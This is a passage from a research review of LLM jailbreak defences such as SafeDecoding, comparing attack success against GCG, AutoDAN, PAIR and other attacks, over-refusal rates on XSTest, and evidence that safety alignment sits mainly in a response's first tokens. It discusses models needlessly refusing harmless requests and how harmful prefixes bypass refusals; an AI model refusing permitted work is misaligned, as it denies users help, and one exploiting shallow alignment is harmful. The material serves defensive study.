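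SafeDecoding lowered attack success in every row, often by a lot, but needless refusals rose in both studies that counted them. Llama2 refused 80 of the 250 XSTest prompts without a defence and 194 with SafeDecoding. On OR-Bench-Hard, SafeDecoding cut the share of prompts the model answered from 7.7% to 0.5%.

SafeDecoding's restriction to shared tokens is a likely explanation. It keeps a harmless request from being refused only if the original model ranks refusal-opening tokens low. Llama2 already refuses a third of XSTest, so "I" and "Sorry" are probably close behind the first choice on many of the prompts it answers, and amplification can move them into first place. Vicuna refuses far less, so it has fewer prompts where a refusal token is that close.

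The size of the rise on Llama2 is uncertain. SSD's developers measured a much smaller one, from 20.0% to 28.4%, using a judge model. Li, Jiang and Wei used Llama2's official system prompt, which tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content, and this may have brought more harmless prompts close to refusal. They also give no separate rule for counting refusals on XSTest. If they used the phrase list from their attack tests, which includes "illegal" and "not possible", they would have counted some good answers as refusals. 77.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would experience, but both studies found an increase.

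Other defences also cause needless refusals. In tests by Li, Jiang and Wei, their own method raised Llama2's refusal rate on XSTest to 66.4%, and PAT, which adds an optimised string to the prompt, raised it to 78.0%. PAT still let through 16.6% of attacks, so SafeDecoding was much better than PAT at the same rate of needless refusals.

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less favourable to it.

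| Defence on Vicuna-7B | Attack success, average of 13 attacks | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Safety finetuning | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 31.3% | 14.0% |
| ICD (example refusal in the prompt) | 29.1% | 13.2% |
| Aligner (second model corrects the response) | 26.5% | 8.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Goal prioritisation (prompt puts safety first) | 10.2% | 17.6% |
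| Prompt Guard (classifier checks the request) | 0.0% | 5.2% |

ICD and Aligner both beat SafeDecoding on attack success and on needless refusals, although ICD's lead is slight. XSTest is an easy test for Prompt Guard, which looks perfect here, because the classifier flags prompts that resemble jailbreaks and XSTest consists of short, plain questions. A long role-playing prompt with an innocent purpose would be a harder test.

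### Comparing the two increases

A general habit of refusing can look like discrimination between harmful and harmless requests when refusal rates are compared in percentage points, as in the earlier example. The odds of refusal are more informative, because the habit would multiply them by the same factor in both groups.

The next table gives these factors for SafeDecoding, worked out from the published rates. It treats every failed attack as a refusal.

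| Test | Odds of refusing harmful requests | Odds of refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MOSSBench | × 2.8 | × 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MOSSBench | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, 13 attacks and XSTest | × 3.5 | × 3.0 |
| Llama2-7b-chat, 5 attacks and XSTest | × 46 | × 7.4 |

The factors in the first three rows are close, which is roughly what a general increase in refusals would produce. The averages are taken over prompts that vary a lot, and the harmless rates for LLaVA are based on only a few refusals, so small differences between the columns mean little.

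On Llama2, by contrast, the odds of refusing rose about six times as much for attacks as for XSTest prompts. SafeDecoding could be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but the type of attack may also explain the difference. Attack success fell most for RS, which uses random search to find a suffix that makes particular opening tokens likely. RS succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and never with SafeDecoding, which intervenes at those same tokens. With SafeDecoding, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and nests it in a scenario, still succeeded 8% of the time on Llama2 and 31% on Vicuna-13B.

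Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, give further reason to think that different methods can produce the same refusal. They gave Llama2 50 GCG prompts under each of four defences. Every response opened with "I" under SafeDecoding, under Self-Reminder, and under a defence that splits words into smaller tokens. Llama2 also opened with "I" whenever it refused the plain versions of these requests. The defences appear to restore the refusal that the model would have given without the attack, which a defence can do without recognising harm itself.

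XSTest could provide a fairer test, because it also has 200 unsafe prompts in a similar style to its harmless ones. Running SafeDecoding on both sets and comparing the two factors would remove the effect of the jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the harmless prompts, as do Li, Jiang and Wei.

### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why the difference SafeDecoding amplifies could contain needless refusals, though they don't test SafeDecoding. They finetuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. In the two larger models, refusal rates rose together during training, to over 90% for toxic prompts and over 20% for harmless prompts that only seemed toxic.

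Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let *z*(*x*) be the logits for the first token after a harmful prompt *x*, and let *G* be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those logits. With learning rate η, the step changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top} G$$

The same weights also produce the logits for every other prompt *x′*, which therefore change by approximately

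$$\Delta z(x') \approx \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\,K(x',x)\,G, \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

*K* measures how similarly the outputs for the two prompts depend on the weights. When *K* is large, a training step that makes "Sorry" more likely after *x* also makes it more likely after *x′*, even if *x′* never appears in the training data.

Lu and colleagues tracked the size of *K* for 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only seemed toxic and 25 ordinary ones. *K* was large between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, and finetuning barely changed it. This supports their account of the spillover, although the size of *K* alone doesn't determine which tokens gain probability.

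The spillover can reach ordinary requests. During finetuning of the smallest model, the probability of a set of refusals to a prompt about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. That is the same size as the harmless drift in the earlier worked example, where an α of 3 was enough to change the opening word.

Xu and colleagues include no ordinary instructions in their finetuning set to counteract this spillover. Their set is also much smaller than Lu and colleagues', and they train on it only briefly, so their copies could have more or less spillover than Lu and colleagues' models. The harmless questions in SecDecoding's finetuning set should reduce the spillover to ordinary requests, but their effect on alarming requests depends on how alarming the questions are.

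### What usefulness scores miss

Needless refusals can barely show up on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it strictly from left to right. With either Self-Reminder or RPO, another prompt-based defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points respectively.

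MT-Bench may also understate the damage to short answers. Wang, Weng and colleagues found that SafeDecoding cut Vicuna's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a sentence from 86.2% to 64.5% and its score for picking the best reply in a dialogue from 48.3% to 31.4%, while its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.16. On Llama2, sentiment accuracy fell much less, from 90.9% to 87.2%, but the dialogue score fell by almost as much as on Vicuna.

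A sentiment label may be only one or two tokens long, so SafeDecoding can determine the whole answer. In a long MT-Bench answer, the original model writes everything after the second token and can recover from an odd opening. This would explain the pattern, but the results call for some caution because the same table gives Vicuna-7B a score of 98.2% on GSM8K, supposedly the share of problems solved, whereas Shen and colleagues measured 21.5%.

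### Why the attack success rates disagree

The independent results for Vicuna-7B vary far more than sampling error would allow.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Xu and colleagues, AdvBench | Wang, Weng and colleagues, AdvBench | Wang, Weng and colleagues, HarmBench | Zhang and colleagues, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 89% → 4% | 92% → 7% | 82% → 32% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 78% → 20% | 69% → 17% | 92% → 66% |
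| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 75% → 8% | 80% → 16% | 64% → 30% |

AdvBench and HarmBench are different sets of harmful requests, but the choice between them explains little of the disagreement, because Wang, Weng and colleagues got fairly similar results on both. They used the finetuned copies that Xu and colleagues had released, and came close to the original result for GCG. AutoDAN did much better against SafeDecoding in their tests than in the original ones, possibly because they generated their own attack prompts and used a classifier of harmful text instead of phrase matching.

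The results from Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the rest. In their tests, DeepInception succeeded against SafeDecoding 60% of the time, compared with 0% in the original tests. They used 50 HarmBench requests and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. A stricter judge doesn't easily explain the higher rate, because it would normally raise the rates without a defense too, and for GCG and PAIR those are lower than in the other studies. The judge could still be stricter on defended responses in particular. Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks such as DeepInception often count as successes when the model has only told a vague story or repeated the question.

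The finetuned copy is another possible cause. *AISafetyLab* doesn't specify which copy it used, and Shen and colleagues' comparison of experts showed that the choice matters a great deal.

The choice of judge can change the attack success rate considerably, even on identical responses. On undefended Llama2, Li, Jiang and Wei measured a rate of 46.0% with phrase matching and 31.8% with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate was lower because they counted only responses that it scored 10 out of 10 for harm. With SafeDecoding, the two rates were 1.8% and 1.0%, so it blocked nearly all of these attacks on Llama2 by either measure.

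### Use in products

Zhang and colleagues include SafeDecoding in their public toolkit, which lets researchers apply it to a model with a few lines of code. The four groups that compared it with other defences on attack success and on either usefulness or needless refusals all did so in laboratory tests of open models. None of them documents a developer using it in a deployed system, and its inclusion in a toolkit isn't evidence of such use.

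## How far into a response the difference reaches

SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens of a response, so it relies on the opening largely determining the rest. Some studies have tested this by measuring at each position how much a chat model's predictions differ from those of its pretrained base model. Others give a model a fixed opening and let it continue. The classic measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and come mostly from models with about 7 billion parameters. They also reflect changes unrelated to refusals.

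### Where the chat model picks a different token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 varied instructions by greedy decoding. For every token of every answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the part of the answer before it, then looked up how high the base model ranked that token.

On average, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions, and second or third at another 14.5%. At the remaining 7.8%, or about 23 tokens in a 300-token answer, the base model would probably have written something else. This share was similarly low for all three pairs tested, which were Llama 2 with its chat version, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct.

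The base and chat models disagree more often near the start of a response. As the response goes on, the KL divergence between them falls and the base model assigns a higher probability to the chat model's token. Soon after the fifth position, the chat model's token ranks better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions.

In this test the base model always continues an answer that the chat model began. It can carry on with the chat model's response once it has the beginning, but the two models may still write different responses on their own. A base model given only the question may repeat it or make up new ones, even if it could write the answer fluently after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

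Some of the decline would probably occur with any two competent models, because text gets easier to predict as it gets longer. For example, after nine items of a numbered list, the format of the tenth is easy to predict. Running the same test on two unrelated base models would show how much of the decline is specific to alignment.

A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes a lot. If the base model gives a token 40% and the chat model gives it 95%, the position counts as unchanged as long as the token ranks first in both. A method that amplifies differences in probability would still have a large difference to amplify there.

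### A harmful answer, one token at a time

Lin and colleagues' averages describe assistant answers in general. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at harmful requests in particular. They took the 330 requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. For a request *x* with harmful answer *y*, they computed the KL divergence at each position *k*:

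$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the harmful answer before token *k*. At the first position, both models condition only on the request. At the tenth, they also condition on the first nine tokens of the answer, which neither model generated.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the base and chat models is much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a chat model has the start of a harmful answer in its context, it predicts the next token much as the base model does, even though it would not have written that answer itself. This complements the result from Lin and colleagues, who gave the base model the chat model's answers and also found that the two models mostly agree on how to continue.

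A low divergence can still accompany a real difference in behaviour. Suppose that at some late position the chat model has a 5% chance of breaking off with a refusal and the base model has a 1% chance. If that is their only disagreement, the divergence is 0.04. At the first position, refusal chances of 98% and 30% would give a divergence of 1.09, about 26 times as large. But if the late chances held for 20 tokens in a row, the chat model would break off 64% of the time under sampling, and the base model 18%.

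Given the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided harmful output 44% of the time in Qi and colleagues' test and 66% of the time in a test by Wang and colleagues, who developed SSD. It's hard to know how much of this comes from safety training without the base model's rate on the same test. Still, protection that depends on how a response begins largely fails when that beginning is replaced.

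### Forcing a refusal to start

Chat models from this period phrase their refusals very uniformly. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test what such words do by themselves, Qi and colleagues put them at the start of the response and had both the chat models and their base models continue from there. The table gives the share of requests that led to output GPT-4 judged harmful.

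| Model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The longest opening removed nearly all the harmful output from both base models, without any change to their weights. In ordinary text, someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do the thing. A model learns this pattern in pretraining, so safety training doesn't have to teach it how a refusal continues. Safety training mainly has to get the model to start refusing the right requests.

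Training can therefore make harmful answers rare by changing only how responses open. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a base model opens in a harmful way 60% of the time and completes the answer in half of those cases, for a total of 30%. If training cuts the first number to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total drops to 0.05%. The model would then pass almost any test in which it writes its own opening. The forced openings show that training can work this way, and the KL curve is the evidence that it did in these chat models.

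Forcing only "I apologize" works less well than forcing "I apologize, but I cannot", since the shorter phrase can also continue with "for the delay". Adding "but I cannot" cut the remaining harmful output from about 14% to 1% or 2%. SafeDecoding sets only two tokens, which may help explain the 31 reversals that Xu and colleagues counted.

GPT-4 has a known bias towards responses that contain apologies, and these forced openings could have triggered it. But GPT-4 still marked 14% of the responses that began with "I apologize" as harmful, and such a bias seems unlikely to explain a drop from 85% to 1%. More importantly, the test included only harmful requests. A base model with a forced "I cannot" would presumably refuse a request for a recipe too, so the results show how refusals continue but don't show when a model should start one.

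### Base models that refuse without help

Base models also start some refusals by themselves. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three of them on 100 harmful requests and checked whether the responses began with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary.

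Chat training multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by about ten and left the odds of refusing a harmless one unchanged. It looks like the model got better at telling the two apart, rather than more likely to refuse in general. However, chat training also teaches a model to answer questions, which could cancel out a rise in needless refusals. The post's harmless requests also appear to be everyday instructions, which models rarely refuse.

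Exposure to chatbot refusals during pretraining may not explain why all three base models refused harmful requests. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of them, and its training data predates ChatGPT. The other two, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, are newer than ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may well include its output. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had mixed in instruction data.

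Its refusals were of a different kind. They were short and blunt, and often claimed that the model didn't understand the request or couldn't help. People often write "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" online, so the model may be imitating ordinary replies that have no connection to safety. The prompt also matters a lot. Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt was a bare "User" and "Assistant" template. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were of the "I don't know how" type.

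The post also compared the models internally. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states controls whether it refuses. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction to the base model's hidden states produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. Using the chat model's direction this way worked less well for LLaMA 1, so its chat version may have learned to refuse in a partly new way.

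### Writing the refusal in directly

If a few words are enough to start a refusal, a program can insert them without using a safety-finetuned model. The defence in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) does this for requests that a detector has flagged. The detector works out how the model's weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely response to the request, and does the same for "Sorry". It compares each change with the average change for ten unsafe example requests, using only the parts of the weights that best separate unsafe examples from safe ones. If both are similar enough, the program begins the response with one or two preset refusal tokens and the model writes the rest.

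This guarantees how the response to a flagged request begins, whatever the sampling settings, and adds only 13 to 18 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. The difficult part is then detecting which requests to flag. Chiniya and colleagues tested detectors on XSTest. Their published false-positive rates for the detectors and SafeDecoding look lower than they should because they divide by all 450 prompts, not just the harmless ones. The counts below therefore come from their precision and recall figures.

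| Method | Harmless prompts refused or flagged (of 250) | Unsafe prompts missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, greedy decoding | 115 | 7 |
| SafeDecoding | 203 | 0 |
| GradSafe (an earlier detector that uses only "Sure") | 32 | 10 |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 15 | 18 |

The new detector raised fewer than half as many false alarms as GradSafe here. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, it raised more than GradSafe, about 129 compared with 79 among 4,717 harmless prompts.

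The comparison with SafeDecoding is misleading, because the last two rows of the table seem to describe the detectors alone. The method can only add refusals to those the model already makes, yet in the table it misses more unsafe prompts than the undefended models do. A complete system would catch some of those 18 missed prompts through the model's own refusals. It would also keep the 115 needless refusals that the models make without a defence, so its count of needless refusals would be far higher than 15.

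SafeDecoding's 203 needless refusals are close to the 194 that Li, Jiang and Wei found on Llama2. It also refused about two thirds of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which is harder to believe because its MT-Bench scores were nearly unchanged in other studies. The finetuned copy or the phrase list may have caused the high rate.

None of these figures measure whether the model keeps refusing after the preset words, and phrase matching couldn't measure that. The best evidence for using preset words is still the forced-opening experiment, in which forcing two words left more harmful output than forcing five.

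### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of the difference at the start of a response to the training data and the rewards. People who write example refusals put them at the start, because hardly anyone would write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one.

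In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that once a response is long enough, the base model is nearly certain of each next token, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. They derive mathematically that the later tokens then contribute very little to the training gradient, so training changes mainly the early ones.

Safety finetuning changes the start of a refusal most because training on a token pushes up its logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the base model gives "I" a 5% chance of opening the response to a harmful request, and gives "request" a 98% chance after "I cannot fulfill your". The push is 0.95 for "I" and 0.02 for "request", so it is almost 50 times as large for the first token. Lyu and colleagues show that this pattern persists over many training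 steps if the steps are small enough, both for ordinary finetuning and for DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They assume that training corrects the opening, and prove only that the later predictions stay close to the base model's.

The paper's measurements support the assumption only loosely. They cover Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, as the account predicts, but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. At an average probability of 0.5, the average push is also 0.5, which is at least half of what an early token could get, and a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones.

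A weaker form of the account is consistent with this. Lyu and colleagues point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because several wordings are usually possible. If the model gives "provide" and "give" similar probabilities, the remaining training affects which word it uses in a refusal it would have continued anyway. So late tokens may get plenty of training that has little to do with whether the model refuses. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

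*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration in early tokens to their position. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and influence everything after them, so on this view they receive stronger gradients whatever the text contains.

A surprising token late in a response should have little effect on training if position is what matters, but a large effect if predictability is. A refusal that comes after 20 tokens of a harmful answer is such a surprise, and models do learn from these examples, as the small model in SSD did. That favours predictability, though position could still have a smaller effect. Qi and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with predictability. When they finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the first few tokens were the ones to which the model gave low probability, and they had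 by far the largest gradients.

If predictability is the cause, the difference that SafeDecoding uses should be even more concentrated at the start of the response than the difference between base and chat models. Xu and colleagues finetuned each copy on refusals that mostly came from the original model, so the original model already gives the later tokens of those refusals a high probability. Measuring the KL divergence between an original model and its safety-finetuned copy at each token position would test this.

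### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the answer, so the first tokens they produce are no longer the start of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) builds a small version of this into a chat model, which writes an assessment and a decision before its reply. The paper reports that the safety-relevant probability moves from the refusal's opening words to this earlier step. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. This suggests that the single point of failure has at least partly moved, although the paper claims to have removed it. However, the paper also reports that training made the reply itself harder to steer.

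In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a reasoning model's chain of thought affects refusal. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request they sampled five chains of thought, and from each chain five final answers, which a judge scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain always leads to refusal and another always to compliance, the scores vary widely across the request's 25 answers but not among the five from the same chain.

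That was a common pattern in all four models, so whether a model refuses often isn't determined before the reasoning starts. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome hardly ever changed once the reasoning was fixed (the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003). Many other requests got a refusal every time. For those, the refusal might have been determined at the start, or different chains of reasoning might have led to the same result.

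Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times to find where the outcome forms. They chose 32 requests per model for which different chains had led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

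On one request about a crime, the small model refused all 15 times when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. When the reasoning began as if the model itself were working out how a person might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. A second model distilled from the same teacher reacted to these openings in much the same way. So a distilled model's safety can be about as shallow as an ordinary chat model's, except that it depends on how the reasoning begins. GPT-OSS-20B may differ because its safety training used its reasoning, but it is also more than twice as large.

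Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, instead place the critical point at the end of the reasoning, in the last few tokens before the answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's hidden state at one token. In reasoning models with poor safety results, this estimate rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then fell abruptly at those last few tokens. Models with better safety results had little or no such drop.

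Both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but one seems to find the model's decision in the first sentence and the other in the last few tokens. The probe may partly explain this. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could have learned to detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. A high estimate in the middle of the reasoning would then mean only that the subject is harmful. The first sentence could already have determined that the model will comply, even though the estimate drops only when the answer is about to start.

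Some of their evidence doesn't depend on this reading of the probe. They found a small set of attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) that lowered the refusal estimate at the drop. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often. So something late in the process works against refusal in these models, whether or not they "intended" to refuse earlier.

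A small medical study also suggests that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reads out a model's internal processing as text while the model handles a request. Before the model had written anything, signs of concern about safety appeared in 11 of 14 cases that ended in refusal and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an outright refusal appeared that early in only 5 of the 14, and were concentrated at the start of the answer. In six further cases, the model complied despite the same signs of concern.

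SafeDecoding would need changes to work on a reasoning model. As it stands, it would choose only the first two tokens of the reasoning. In the example about the crime, every opening sentence that Yamaguchi and colleagues list begins with "Okay, so", whether or not it led to a refusal. The wording that affected whether the model refused came after that.

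## Which tokens carry the difference, and what their probabilities show

The probability an ordinary chat model gives to "Sorry" or "Cannot" as the first token of its reply depends on the request, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A program can look up this probability before the model writes anything. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used it to detect harmful requests.

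They began with a slower measure. For each prompt they sampled 100 responses from Llama2 and counted the share that opened with a refusal phrase. To avoid all that sampling, they proposed adding up the probabilities of refusal-opening tokens at the first position:

$$\text{PoRT}(x) = \sum_{t \in R} p(t \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *R* is a list of refusal-opening tokens, and PoRT stands for the probability of a refusal token. Calculating PoRT adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute these probabilities anyway to start its reply.

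When "Sorry" was the only token on the list, its logit and the share of refusals fell on the same side of their medians for 86% of 200 ToxicChat prompts. The correlation between them was weak, though, so the logit gives a rough idea of whether the model is more likely than usual to refuse a prompt, but not of how often it will.

To detect toxic prompts, Hu, Piet and colleagues tested one token at a time, using its logit, which worked better than its probability. The logits of "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" separated 100 toxic prompts from 100 harmless ones with accuracies of 75.5% to 81%, about as well as counting refusals in 100 responses (80.5%). The logits did better than counting when false alarms had to be rare. With at most one false alarm, the logit of "I" caught 31% of the toxic prompts and the logit of "Sorry" 9%, while counting caught none. Apparently Llama2 refused some of the harmless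 prompts all 100 times, so no threshold on the number of refusals can separate those from the toxic ones.

### A detector trained on every token

The main results in *Toxicity Detection for Free* come from MULI, a detector that uses the whole vocabulary at the first position. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each token's rescaled log-odds by a weight and adds up the results. Training on about 5,000 labelled prompts sets the weights, and a penalty pushes most of them towards zero.

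The table gives the share of toxic prompts each detector caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. LMSYS-Chat-1M is another collection of real user conversations.

| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 34% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 5% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39% | 6% | 64% |
| MULI | 81% | 43% | 67% |

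A single logit detects toxic prompts in ToxicChat fairly well, though Llama Guard, a model finetuned for this task, is clearly better at a 1% false-alarm rate. MULI beats both by a wide margin, but it was the only detector trained on other ToxicChat prompts. When trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, it caught 33% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, still far more than the other detectors. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 31%, less than half of what OpenAI's service caught.

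MULI's success doesn't establish that refusal-opening tokens carry the information. Hu, Piet and colleagues also built the detector on GPT-2, a 2019 model that was never trained to refuse. It caught 41% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 9% at 0.1%, roughly matching Llama Guard and OpenAI's service. The regression was probably using the subject of the prompt instead, which affects the likely next words in any language model. Safety training does seem to add some information beyond the subject, because the detector caught about twice as many toxic prompts at the 1% rate when built on Llama2, and models that resisted jailbreaks better generally made better detectors.

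A token's weight can differ between training sets. In the version with the most ToxicChat training data, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the top 1% of tokens pointing towards toxicity, but "Sorry" had a weight near zero. With LMSYS-Chat-1M as the training data, "Sorry" and "I" were both in the top 3%. A token can be informative even if its weight is near zero. If "Sorry" and "Unable" rise together, the penalty favors keeping only one of them in the regression.

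Much of the information is in tokens that the model would almost never pick. When the regression used plain probabilities instead of their logarithms, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 81% to 1%. Some of the drop may come from a poor regression fit, since nearly all the probabilities are close to zero. Still, SafeDecoding can make little use of this information because its rule is barely affected by changes in the probabilities of such rare tokens.

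MULI's worst errors also suggest that it responds partly to vocabulary. The highest-scoring harmless prompts were mostly mild requests for something risqué. One of the lowest-scoring toxic prompts was a long, dry request to compare the names in two biographies, one of which contained a single obscene sentence.

### Predicting the kind of response

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, used the first token to predict the type of response, so that companies could avoid paying for unneeded text. They recorded the log-probabilities of the first token for about 3,000 chats, then classified each chat as a refusal, a reply to thanks, a reply to a greeting, or ordinary chat, using the most common label among its three nearest neighbours. Accuracy was above 99% on three small open models, 97.4% on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The providers of the last two disclose only the 20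 most likely tokens. For two reasoning models, they inserted an empty chain of thought so that the next token would be the first of the reply, and accuracy was 99.8%.

These figures probably overstate how well the classifier works. A chat got the refusal label if it ended with an AdvBench request, regardless of what the model would have written, and the ordinary chats came from a set of everyday instructions, so the classifier had to tell apart two very different kinds of request. Each AdvBench request also appeared twice, once alone and once at the end of a longer chat. Kainan and Zychlinski don't mention keeping these pairs together when they split the data for testing, so the nearest neighbour of a test chat may often have been the other chat with the same request.

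Some ordinary chats landed near the refusals. Most of these were requests with something missing, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when the system prompt forbade giving that recipe. The first token seems to reflect that the model is about to decline, whatever the reason, so a high refusal probability does not by itself show that the model has recognised harm.

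### One token, a set of tokens or a whole sentence

The probability that a model refuses depends on what it does after each possible first token:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,P(\text{refusal} \mid x, t)$$

PoRT approximates this by setting the second factor to 1 for every token on the list and to 0 for all others.

The approximation is worst for "I". Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 40% both on a harmful request and on a request for a cover letter, which is written in the first person. If a refusal follows "I" 95% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, the true contributions are 38% and 0.4%, but PoRT adds 40% in both cases.

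On the usual test sets, "I" as the first token separates harmful requests from harmless ones well. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct over many requests. "I" averaged 95% on harmful requests, while the most likely token on harmless ones was "Here", at only 26%. But these harmless requests were everyday instructions, which seldom sound dangerous or call for a first-person answer.

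A set of tokens covers models that refuse in more than one way. Arditi and colleagues summed the probabilities of such a set as a quick estimate of how likely a model is to refuse. But the most probable token dominates the sum. If "I" is in the set at 25%, a hundredfold rise in the probability of "Sorry", from 0.001% to 0.1%, barely changes the sum. Without "I", however, the set would miss most of Llama-3's refusals. Someone also has to choose the tokens for each model.

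A third option is the probability of a complete refusal. For a fixed sentence *r*, the program feeds in the sentence one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$\log p(r \mid x) = \sum_k \log p(r_k \mid x, r_{<k})$$

Scoring a whole sentence removes most of the doubt about "I", since "I can't fulfill that request" is hard to read as anything but a refusal. But it measures only one wording, so a model that has switched from "I can't" to "I cannot" would look less inclined to refuse. Longer sentences also get lower scores, so only scores for the same sentence are comparable, unless the program averages over tokens.

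*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 1,000 harmless instructions and a rewritten version of each. A search program had produced the rewrites to make "I can't fulfill that request." as probable as possible. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct visibly refused about a third of the rewrites. Phrase matching found no refusal in its responses to the other 658, but the refusal sentence's average log-probability on those rewrites was −8.4, compared with −24.5 on the original instructions.

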